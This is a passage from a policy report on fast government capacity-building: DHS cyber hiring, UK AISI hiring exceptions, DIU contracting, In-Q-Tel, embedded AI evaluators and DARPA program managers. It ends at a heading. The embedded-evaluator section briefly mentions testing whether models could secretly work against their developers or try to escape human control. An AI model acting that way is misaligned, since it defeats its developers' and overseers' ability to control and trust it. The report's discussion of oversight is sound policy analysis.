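The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had broader hiring power than UK AISI but for years got less out of it. The Border Patrol Agent Pay Reform Act of 2014 let the department create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity jobs, outside many of the usual rules on hiring and pay. The Cybersecurity Talent Management System did not take its present shape until 2019, and delays continued after that, according to FCW (2021). Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on improving government, told senators "That's too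 long" a few months before the system opened in November 2021 (FCW, *DHS recent hiring sprint shows promise, but lawmakers still see gaps*, 2021).

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was slow to hire through its new cyber talent system. Government Executive's *After 7 Years, DHS's New Cyber Talent System Boasts Just One Hire* (2022) reported one new employee in May 2022. By August there were about four, although the department had hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow to* (2022). The total had reached 80 by the following April, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires after nearly two* (2023). By June 2024 the system had produced 345 offers and 189 employees, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*.

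| Date | Months since opening | People hired |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| August 2022 | 9 | About 4 |
| April 2023 | 17 | About 80 |
| June 2024 | 31 | 189 |

The delay before 2021 came largely from the size of the system DHS tried to build. DHS designed a complete alternative to the civil service system, with its own pay structure and aptitude tests in place of credentials, when it could have used the new power to hire a few hundred people under simple temporary rules. It had to build and maintain a specialist team to run the new system. According to DHS, the team needed skills in pay design, labor market analysis, research on psychological testing and managing change across a whole department. Few HR offices employ people with these skills, so DHS had to recruit and organize the team before it could hire cybersecurity experts.

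After the system opened, the rest of the department had to learn to use it. The director of CISA told Congress in 2023 that integrating it across DHS had "been a real project". By mid-2024 only three parts of DHS had access to it: CISA, the emergency management agency and the chief information officer's own office, according to FedManager's *Filling Critical Cyber Jobs Focus of House Hearing*. Unfamiliarity with hiring exceptions is a common problem. In fiscal 2024 about a quarter of federal hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities they already had, the Federation of American Scientists noted.

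Candidates also had to accept the job and then wait to start. Some of the gap between 345 offers and 189 employees must be people who were still in vetting, but others will have declined or given up.

DHS hired faster with simpler tools. In the summer of 2021, before the new system opened, the department ran a 60-day hiring drive and announced that it had brought in nearly 300 cybersecurity staff, more than it hired through the new system in that system's first two and a half years. Some of those people had probably started the hiring process before the drive began, but the contrast is still striking. Senior officials had made the drive a priority for two months, and the HR staff already knew the procedures.

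Hysen (2024), DHS's chief information officer, defended the system as one of the department's most innovative and successful tools for attracting cybersecurity talent. Hiring did speed up, from fewer than five people a month in the first 17 months to nearly eight a month in the next 14. A system that took seven years to design could still prove worthwhile over twenty. But an agency that must have testers in place before the next generation of AI models comes out cannot wait that long, and would do better with a narrow exception that its HR staff can use at once.

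UK AISI had advantages that DHS lacked. It was small, it wanted only a few kinds of specialist, and it needed only one regulator's permission to widen an existing exception. It also built up a team to use that permission. According to UK AISI's spring 2026 job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a specialist team seeks out researchers and engineers who would not normally be available to government. By then the institute had grown to around 250 staff.

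### Exceptions and favoritism

Open competition exists partly to stop ministers and managers from giving public jobs to their friends, and any exception weakens that protection. In Britain in 2024, critics accused the new Labour government of cronyism over several senior appointments of people with links to the party. The Commission reviewed appointments that departments had made by exception that July and August. According to Brecknell's *Appointments row* (2024), it was "largely satisfied" with the departments' procedures, and there were considerably fewer such appointments than in previous years.

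However, the review found that some departments had not fully justified an appointment or its length, and some had no central record of their exceptions. The Commission made six recommendations. When it checked a year later, about half of the organizations had fully implemented them and the rest had partly done so.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK AISI's parent department, made 16 appointments by exception in July and August 2024. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the department explained that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute.

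The main safeguards are fixed terms, advance approval for high salaries, audits, and publication of the names of appointees on senior pay. Advance approval may be weaker than it sounds. In the year to March 2025 the Commission considered 461 requests, approved 421 as submitted and refused eight. Refusals may be rare because departments drop weak cases after talking to the Commission, which encourages early contact, but the Commission could also be too accommodating. Audits are a stronger check. They helped uncover 234 breaches of the recruitment rules that year, up from 71, and a common serious breach was making an appointment above the salary threshold without approval.

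Open competition protects well against favoritism only if it tests candidates properly, and in the United States it often has not. The Federation of American Scientists found that 90% of open federal job announcements relied solely on a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own abilities and an HR review of their résumés. The exception lets UK AISI's recruits skip open competition, but they still have to pass technical tests and several interviews. For an engineering job, that is arguably closer to selection on merit than an open competition based on self-ratings and résumés.

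Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. The field is small, so the institute recruits from the companies whose models it tests, and its two-year terms make it likely that some staff will return to them. Departing British civil servants may need permission to take certain outside jobs, and the government can attach conditions. UK AISI's *People Operations Lead*, another job advertisement, lists these rules among the routine work of the institute's HR team. Publishing names also helps, because anyone can look up where a new head of testing worked before, but outsiders can't see which candidates the institute did not hire.

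## Buying technology outside the ordinary procurement rules

Even a technology agency with enough staff has to buy much of what it uses from private companies, and procurement rules can delay those purchases just as hiring rules can delay recruitment. The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military faster. DIU developed a much simpler way to sign contracts, but some of its products went years without an order after working in tests.

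### The steps in an ordinary contract

Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that ran to some 2,000 pages until the government began rewriting it in 2025. An office that wants to buy something first describes it in writing, usually in detail, because companies will compete to meet that description. It then studies the market, estimates the price, drafts a plan for the purchase, and secures money and approvals. Large purchases need approval from several layers of officials, and this stage can take longer than the competition.

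A contracting officer, the official authorized to sign contracts for the government, then announces the purchase. The officer normally waits at least 15 days before issuing the full request for proposals and gives companies at least 30 days to reply. Evaluators score the proposals, which can run to hundreds of pages, against the criteria in the request. The officer may negotiate with the strongest bidders and take revised offers before choosing a winner. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, Congress's audit office, which has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract until GAO decides.

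These steps make it hard to steer money to a friend, and they work reasonably well when the government knows exactly what it wants. They work badly for new technology because the office may not know what companies can already do, and a description that takes a year to approve may be out of date by then. A start-up may also lack the cash to wait, or the special accounting system that some federal contracts require.

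### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is a US government contract that is exempt from most federal procurement rules. The agency and the company can negotiate terms that those rules would otherwise set, such as who owns any inventions and how the company keeps its accounts.

The term "other transactions" comes from NASA's founding law of 1958, which lists the usual kinds of deal the agency may make and then adds "such other transactions as may be necessary". Richard Dunn, DARPA's first general counsel, said in a Statecraft interview that the law's drafter added the phrase after officials kept asking him whether unusual deals would break the rules. NASA soon used this authority for Telstar 1, a communications satellite that AT&T designed, built and owned. AT&T paid NASA to launch it in 1962.

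In 1989 Congress gave DARPA the same power, for research only. Dunn, who had proposed it, saw research as the first step toward an alternative to the whole procurement system. The first agreement, with a chip start-up in April 1990, was about five pages long and entitled the government to a payback if the product succeeded. When the company publicized the deal, it looked as though the government had bought a stake in a private firm, which many officials opposed on principle. The Pentagon moved DARPA's director to another job and sent all later agreements through procurement officials. Dunn recalls that this slowed the agreements for about a year and a half.

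Congress later extended the agreements to military prototypes. In 2015 it made that power permanent and broadened the military's right to go straight from prototype to production. The military can skip a second competition if companies competed for the prototype and the winner completed it successfully.

An agency can hold this power for decades without using it much. According to Dunn, the Energy Department had the power from 1977, but Congress had to push it into using the power in 2005. He thinks many agencies hand the agreements to their procurement staff, who treat them as one more type of contract. Dunn is not neutral, since he helped write the law and wants agencies to use it more, but his account is plausible because federal managers are unaware of their own hiring exceptions.

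### DIU's slow start and relaunch

Defense secretary Ash Carter opened DIU, then called DIUx (the x stood for "experimental"), in Mountain View, California, in April 2015. According to DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, in its first phase it mainly introduced the military to Silicon Valley and measured success by how much interest the two sides showed. It had little money and no quick way to sign a contract, so a company could have a promising meeting and still have to go through the ordinary procurement process.

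In May 2016 Carter replaced the unit's leaders and had it report directly to him. DIU then introduced the commercial solutions opening, a simplified competition that ends in an other transaction agreement, and signed 12 agreements by the end of that September. These first agreements came more than a year after DIU opened but only about four months after its relaunch, when it gained a way to buy technology.

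GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes how a commercial solutions opening works:

1. A military office brings DIU a problem, and DIU's staff check that companies already sell something that might solve it.
2. DIU posts a short, broadly worded problem statement for about ten days. Companies usually reply with at most five pages of text or 15 slides.
3. DIU invites the most promising companies to pitch.
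4. It asks the best of those for a full proposal, negotiates terms and signs a prototype agreement. The pitches, negotiation and signing should take 60 to 90 days.
5. The company builds and tests its prototype over 12 to 24 months.
6. If the prototype works, the military office can buy the product without a new competition.

Neither the first step nor the last has an expected time, and both depend heavily on offices outside DIU.

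A broad problem statement lets the government learn what is available before it commits. DIU received 132 proposals for a project to link government and commercial satellite networks. It could afford eight agreements at first and added a ninth when it received more money. In another project, the Air Force and other offices wanted to use commercial data to spot interference with satellite navigation. DIU signed agreements for different prototypes for different users. An ordinary contract would have pushed the offices to agree on one description in advance.

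### Award times and production

GAO calculated that DIU's agreements from fiscal 2016 to 2023 took about 172 days on average to award, and that 85% missed the 90-day target. DIU officials looked into the causes in 2023 and kept the target, but called it an ideal they could not reach in the near term.

The counts below come from DIU's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023), its 2023 report, and *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck* (2025), its then director's testimony to Congress. The award times are DIU's figures, as reported by Federal News Network for 2016 to 2019, Edwards (2022) for 2021, DIU's own report for 2022, and Edwards (2024) for 2023. US fiscal years end in September.

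| Fiscal year | Proposals received | Prototype agreements | Average days to award | Products moving to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 275 | 12 | 187 (mid-2016 to end of 2018) | 0 |
| 2017 | 282 | 47 | | 3 |
| 2018 | 310 | 35 | | 3 |
| 2019 | 425 | 57 | 127 | 8 |
| 2020 | 1,016 | 56 | | 13 |
| 2021 | 1,116 | 72 | 137 | 8 |
| 2022 | 1,636 | 81 | 142 | 17 |
| 2023 | 1,768 | 90 | 197 | 10 |
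| 2024 | 2,436 | 81 | | 13 |

DIU's apparent sharp slowdown in 2023, from 142 days to 197, may come from a change in how it counted. Its 2022 report describes the 142 days in one place as business days, which would be about 199 calendar days. If the 2023 figure is in calendar days, the pace hardly changed. Either way, DIU has never averaged close to 90 days.

DIU's workload has also grown much faster than its output. About 13% of proposals won an agreement in 2019, but only about 3% did in 2024, so staff had to read far more proposals for each contract. In 2022 DIU was seeking more staff to increase its contracting capacity and get closer to its target. DIU's figures do not include a matched set of ordinary contracts, so it is hard to say how much time the simplified competition saves.

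DIU reports that 56% of its completed projects had led to production by 2024, up from 41% in 2021. It counts a project as completed once at least one company has finished its prototype. By 2024, 75 products had moved to production, equal to 14% of the 531 agreements DIU had signed. That figure understates DIU's success, since many prototypes were unfinished and DIU often pays several companies to attempt the same problem. But 56% probably overstates it, because DIU counts any production or service contract, and Acquisition Talk (2022) pointed out that this definition sets no minimum size or impact. Of the first 52 products to move to production, 16 joined a "program of record", an established military program with its own place in long-term budgets.

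DIU put the value of its prototype agreements at $204.8 million in 2022 and $403.8 million in 2024. Its report for 2023 gives two figures, $298 million and $502.2 million, and the larger one fits its running totals better. By the end of 2023, its production contracts had a combined ceiling of $5.5 billion, which is the most the government may spend under them. Actual orders can be much smaller.

GAO's main criticism in 2025 was that DIU could not show whether it was solving the military's most important problems. Three of the five performance goals in DIU's earlier strategy had no measurable target. In a new strategy in August 2023, DIU promised new measures by February 2024, but it still had none in September 2024. Its available funding, including that of two smaller programs it absorbed, grew from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024. DIU accepted GAO's recommendations.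 GAO's William Russell told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly, so the criticism was about whether it could do so at scale.

### The Oracle protest

DIU's best-known legal defeat was over the right to skip a second competition. In 2017 REAN Cloud won a prototype agreement through DIU to move software for the military's transport command onto commercial cloud computing. In February 2018 the Army, which handled the contract, gave REAN a production agreement worth up to $950 million that other defense agencies could also use. The Pentagon soon cut the ceiling to $65 million.

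Oracle, a much larger cloud company that had not competed for the prototype, protested to GAO and won in May 2018. GAO found that the Army had not met two conditions in the law. The prototype agreement did not provide for follow-on production, and REAN had not finished the prototype because the Army had added work. GAO recommended that the Army end the production agreement.

Oracle's case shows why skipping the second competition is controversial. A large company may reasonably ignore a small prototype competition and then miss a contract worth hundreds of millions. DIU's supporters can answer that the first competition was open to everyone and that the winner had to prove its product, which few ordinary bidders do. Both arguments have merit, but the conditions GAO enforced were easy to meet. The Army only had to say in the original agreement that production might follow, and finish the prototype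 work before going ahead with it. GAO hears few complaints about other transaction agreements because they fall outside most procurement law, but it can still decide whether an agency was entitled to use one.

### Waiting for production money

DIU usually does not control the money for production. Even at the prototype stage, the military offices it works with supplied more than 90% of the funds between 2016 and 2023. The armed services often draft their budgets about two years before the money arrives, so a product that proves itself this year may have no budget for some time. People in the defense industry call this gap the "valley of death".

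In 2019, for example, two companies completed prototypes of the Navy's small undersea vehicle, a robot that searches the ocean floor for mines, but the Navy did not award a production contract until 2023. The contract, worth up to $350 million, was the largest to come out of a DIU project, according to Defense News (2024).

At DIU's typical speeds, a faster award would have made little difference. Suppose DIU took its average 172 days to sign the agreement, the prototype took 18 months, and the wait for production was four years. The whole process would last almost six years. Meeting the 90-day target would save 82 days, or less than 4% of that time, and cutting one year from the wait would save about 17%. An agency that measures only its award time can therefore improve on that measure every year while its users notice almost no difference.

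GAO does not explain the Navy's delay, and lack of money may be only part of the cause. DIU officials told GAO that a working prototype can stall because the program office cannot secure long-term funding. But some of these delays may be rejections, because a service that declines to budget for a working product may have decided it prefers something else. DIU's figures do not distinguish delays from rejections.

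Cases where money came early suggest that funding is often the constraint. A company took 18 months to develop a new camera system for the air defenses around Washington. In May 2023 a Pentagon fund for moving new technology into production provided $16.77 million, which DIU says brought the system into use several years sooner. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DIU $589 million for getting products to troops. DIU spent $15 million of its 2024 money on small drones for Army companies, and Beck told Congress that the project went from idea to first use in six months. The six-month count must have started late, because the Army approved the requirement in June 2023 and did not announce the winning suppliers until September 2024.

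This kind of money only covers the gap until the service includes the product in its own budget. In May 2025 DIU was still working with the Army to secure more money for the drones that year, while the Army planned for later years. DIU now requires every project to have a partner that could plausibly buy the product in quantity.

The Pentagon has also begun to set aside production money before a competition starts. In July 2026, DIU opened a $100 million contest for drone-carrying boats and reserved another $200 million for follow-on prototypes or production (Smith, 2026, *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*). DIU wants the boats in use within 120 days. After the second round of a separate Pentagon drone competition, the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for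 Drone Dominance Program*). Companies that know the size of the order in advance can prepare for it, but the government is less free to back out if the winners disappoint.

Even with funding, a company with a working prototype may still have to wait for access to classified buildings, approval to connect to military networks, and formal testing. DIU began its Bridge Program in August 2026 to tackle these problems. One part will let DIU sponsor security clearances for selected start-ups before they win a major contract (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). An official at the agency that grants the clearances said it was already approving companies five to six times faster, partly by carrying out steps at the same time.

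### From exception to normal practice

Other parts of the Pentagon can now buy in much the same way as DIU. Congress made commercial solutions openings permanent for the department in the fiscal 2022 defense act, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024). In March 2025 defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to use them for software. A month later President Trump called for a complete overhaul of defense purchasing and ordered a shorter Federal Acquisition Regulation, limited mostly to what statutes require. Agencies began adopting the rewritten parts before formal rulemaking was finished.

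The Army has shown that DIU no longer needs to be involved. In April 2026 it announced its own rapid call for electronic warfare equipment, and by September it had awarded two production contracts worth nearly $196 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards $196M for sensors in first production contracts*). The Pentagon has also used other transaction agreements for much more than new weapons. It signed one of these agreements, worth $100 million, with a venture studio, a firm that builds start-ups, to test paying suppliers of shared services only for the costs they eliminate (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*).

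DIU's special route is close to ordinary for the military, at least on paper. Civilian agencies still need Congress to grant them the power to make other transaction agreements, so an AI testing body outside the Pentagon cannot simply copy the method. Even inside the Pentagon, contracting officers trained on the old rules may carry their habits over to the new agreements. DIU trains buyers from other parts of the department in its methods.

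DIU's own position has changed as its method has spread. In January 2026 Hegseth made it a "field activity", a status for organizations that serve the whole department. This gave its director more control over budget and staff but no extra money or people, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 10 U.S.C. § 191 and Section 8044* (2026). In July a new director, Owen West, began reducing its seven technology areas to three: unmanned systems, networks that link sensors to weapons, and what DIU calls "10x" technologies. AI lost its separate portfolio, according to Bennet's *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (2026). By October West had gone on leave to run another drone program, and his deputy, Travis Metz, was acting director, reporting directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*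 (2026).

Other offices can copy DIU's contracts more easily than they can match its staff, many of whom have worked both in the military and in the industries they buy from. One military partner told GAO that AI companies were changing so fast that it would have struggled to assess the market and pick a supplier without DIU's staff.

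## Giving the work to a body outside government

DIU found a quicker way to sign contracts, but its staff still worked under the Pentagon's rules and had to wait for the armed services' budgets. A government can also hand the work to a private nonprofit. Officials decide what they want and pay for it, and the nonprofit hires, invests and signs contracts under its own rules. Its employees aren't on civil service pay scales, and its purchases aren't covered by federal procurement law unless the government writes those rules into its contract with the nonprofit.

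### How the CIA set up In-Q-Tel

By the late 1990s private companies led the way in information technology, and the CIA had few links with them. The lawyer Smith (2014) writes in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* that small start-ups were not interested in government contracts. In *In-Q-Tel*, Yannuzzi, who served on the team that started the venture, recalls that the CIA's leaders decided in early 1998 that the agency could not compete with Silicon Valley for talent and needed a partner there. A few senior employees spent four months that year testing the idea with venture capitalists, company executives and members of Congress.

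They then passed the design to Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin. By February 1999 he had set up In-Q-Tel as an independent nonprofit corporation, and in March the CIA gave it a first contract. In September In-Q-Tel introduced its first chief executive, Gilman Louie, who came from the video game industry. The founding took more than a year and a half from the decision in early 1998, almost as long as ARIA's. Using an outside body therefore did little to speed up the founding, although In-Q-Tel, unlike ARIA, did not need legislation.

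Two documents govern the CIA's relationship with In-Q-Tel. A charter agreement sets the general terms for five years, and a funding contract provides money for one year at a time. In-Q-Tel can therefore plan beyond a single budget, while the CIA can decide each year whether to keep funding it. The CIA modeled the charter on DARPA's other transaction agreements. Ordinary federal contractors often have to impose government rules on their suppliers, but the charter exempts In-Q-Tel from most of these requirements.

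In-Q-Tel does not need the CIA's approval for its deals. It can buy shares in a company, give a grant, form a joint venture or award a contract without competition. The companies can keep ownership of what they invent, and the government gets a permanent free license to use it.

The CIA still draws up the list of problems, through an office in its science and technology directorate called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center. The office also manages the contract and helps bring the resulting products into the agency. At first the CIA limited In-Q-Tel to unclassified work in fields that also had private customers, such as information security.

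In-Q-Tel finds and tests products but does not supply them. If a product works, a CIA unit has to get it from the company under a separate contract. Yannuzzi predicted in 2000 that persuading CIA managers to use the products would be the venture's most important test and probably its hardest.

### What the 2001 panel found

Congress ordered an outside review of In-Q-Tel's strategy, structure, processes, technologies and legal foundation, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit group of business leaders, to carry it out. Thirty of its members, many from venture capital firms and investment banks, did the review, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). Several had been skeptical at first, the panel's chairman said in Nextgov's *CIA's In-Q-Tel still proving its worth* (2001), but they concluded that the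 model made sense and that In-Q-Tel's progress was impressive for a two-year-old venture.

The CIA had given In-Q-Tel about $81 million by June 2001. In-Q-Tel had put $30 million of it into about two dozen projects, according to Route Fifty's *Study says CIA's In-Q-Tel is on right track, but needs fine-tuning* (2001). The rest presumably went to staff and testing or was still unspent. By the panel's count, quoted by IT World Canada, In-Q-Tel had reviewed hundreds of business plans, brought five technologies and services to the CIA for use or demonstration, and carried out three pilots.

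The panel mainly criticized the CIA, which had not clearly stated its technology needs to In-Q-Tel and had no clear plans for using the products, according to Route Fifty's *Give In-Q-Tel more time, review panel says* (2001). The lack of stated needs also made In-Q-Tel's performance hard to judge. The panel recommended giving In-Q-Tel three more years and advised against extending its mission beyond the CIA yet.

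The CIA picked the reviewers, and investors may be inclined to like an investment fund, so their praise is less credible than their criticism, which was aimed at the agency that had picked them. In-Q-Tel could search the market as quickly as its staff could read business plans, but each product then needed a manager inside the CIA who wanted it, had money for it and could connect it to secret systems. The arrangement may have made adoption harder, since those managers had not chosen the products and the CIA could describe its needs to In-Q-Tel only in unclassified terms. Yannuzzi had suggested naming a "product champion" inside the agency for each project and rewarding units that took on risky projects.

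### Later results and conflicts of interest

By August 2006 In-Q-Tel had reviewed more than 5,800 business plans and invested about $150 million in more than 90 companies, according to Cliffipedia's *In-Q-Tel*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. One of them, Keyhole, made the satellite mapping software that became Google Earth. A 2009 investment paid for the development of the Molar Mic, a communication device that clips onto a tooth. The head of the company that makes it told Fortune (2025) that the product would not exist without In-Q-Tel.

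He would not say who buys it, though, and such secrecy makes In-Q-Tel hard to judge in general. As of 2016 it listed 325 investments, of which more than 100 were secret. Outsiders can see that some of its companies became successful, but they can't check how many of the products the CIA uses, which Yannuzzi and the panel both considered the decisive test. Keyhole and the Molar Mic also get much more attention than the investments that failed.

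In-Q-Tel's leaders come from the industries it invests in. When the fund hired a former national cybersecurity chief as its head, *Govt Agencies Aim Capital at Private Sector* (Carlson, 2006) reported that critics considered such partnerships between government and industry risky. The Wall Street Journal found in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with a company it had funded. These connections are not evidence that anyone profited improperly, and a fund needs people who know the market. But In-Q-Tel can skip competition and keep nearly a third of its investments secret, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a bad deal.

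### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest current parallel in AI oversight began in autumn 2026, when two leading AI developers started letting independent evaluators work inside their offices. The parallel is incomplete because the CIA set In-Q-Tel's aims and paid for it, while no government commissions these evaluators and the companies set most of the terms.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same pledge. Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so it lets outsiders see that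 information and report their conclusions.

Six METR employees now use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

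METR had less access under its earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The first major report under the new access came out on 5 November, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. METR had more evidence for its judgment than before, but readers have to take more of that judgment on trust.

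OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The agreements differ considerably in scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers publication and disclosure periods, and the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Company | Work and access | Specific limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Redactions in set categories, which Anthropic interprets |
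| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | Claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal alignment tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
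| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI's general terms |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is the most serious restriction because outsiders know least about those models.

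Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain its working conditions and their limits is an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

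### What a body outside government gains and lacks

An outside body can raise and spend money faster than most testing agencies. METR's *Updates* reports that METR received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, while CAISI had $10 million a year. The commitments may cover several years, but they still let METR pay salaries that a government department could offer only through special allowances or exceptions.

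METR also published quickly. Its November report appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, while UK AISI took six and a half months from its launch to publish test results. METR had a head start because it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and it did not have to set up a government office.

In-Q-Tel also shows that an outside body can last. It was still operating in 2025, 26 years after its founding, while the Pentagon merged the JAIC into another office within four years of creating it. In-Q-Tel's survival depends on its sponsor continuing to renew the contract. METR's position is weaker because donations do not help it if a company withdraws its access.

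The clearest weakness of an outside body is its lack of legal authority. A bank examiner can demand records because a law compels the bank to hand them over. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about closeness is fair, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may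 word its findings cautiously, and outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

Public accountability is also weak. In November a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Legislators might reasonably want to check such a claim before acting on it.

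Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments that others can't inspect. Researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed test to apply. The evidence is therefore more useful than the auditor's verdict, but the companies can redact it. They have a legitimate reason to redact some of it, because it could help competitors build more capable models faster. A government evaluator would have to keep some of the same secrets, but a legislature could arrange for a few of its members to see them in private.

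Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Government money and a legal right of access would remove some of these weaknesses, but someone would still have to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on companies' decisions. The CIA was slow to adopt products that it had asked for and stood to benefit from. An AI company has less reason to welcome a finding that its newest model is unsafe, and under the present agreements it alone decides how to respond.

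## Letting individual program managers decide

The CIA freed In-Q-Tel from many government rules by setting it up as a private nonprofit. DARPA, which is part of the Pentagon, gets much of its freedom by leaving most decisions about a project to one official, the program manager. Several other agencies have copied this arrangement, including the Energy Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E). Most of the evidence on how the arrangement works comes from ARPA-E's internal records, which the agency has let researchers study.

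### How the arrangement developed

DARPA, then called ARPA, was closer to a space agency when it began. The Army, Navy and Air Force had been running rival projects, and part of the argument for a new agency was that their rivalry had let the Soviet Union reach orbit first. The 1958 directive put ARPA in charge. Congress created NASA that summer, and within about a year ARPA's civilian space work had started moving to NASA.

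ARPA then turned to military technology that private companies found too risky. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), Jack Ruina, ARPA's director in the early 1960s, gave program managers wide freedom. Managers could fund ideas that researchers sent in unprompted, and the agency could carry uncommitted money over to the next year.

The program managers' freedom therefore cannot explain why ARPA approved a large rocket within six months of its founding. It better explains why the agency stayed fast later, though the amount of freedom varied. Directors in the 1960s and 1990s tended to pick good people and leave them alone. George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, and Tony Tether, director from 2001, held projects to strict milestones.

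### From an idea to a contract

In 2018 DARPA had roughly 100 program managers and about $3 billion a year for outside research, or around $30 million per manager. Its budget has since grown to $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

Program managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and usually stay three to five years. Their main job is to design a program, a group of projects aimed at one technical goal. A new manager spends months talking to researchers and military users and holding workshops, then makes a case for the program by answering a set of questions that Heilmeier devised. The questions cover what the program would achieve, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who would benefit, what it would cost, and how anyone could tell whether it was working.

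The manager needs approval from the head of one of DARPA's six technical offices and from the agency's director. DARPA then invites proposals. Research teams usually send a short summary first, so that weak candidates don't waste time on a full proposal. The manager chooses among the full proposals without a panel of outside reviewers, and can also help put teams together. To build ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, program manager Robert Taylor chose a team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over the larger company Raytheon, partly because he thought it was a better "cultural fit".

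Once a project starts, the team reports every quarter and has to meet agreed milestones. The manager can change the goals, add money or recommend ending the project early. Programs end after a few years unless a later manager makes the case for a new one.

ARPA-E works in much the same way, although it calls its program managers "program directors" and asks outside experts for reviews, which the directors can ignore. In 2010 it started a $35 million program on batteries for electric cars, with a target cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour when a typical battery system cost $800 to $1,200. The directors funded about ten teams out of 74 full proposals.

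### Why this saves time

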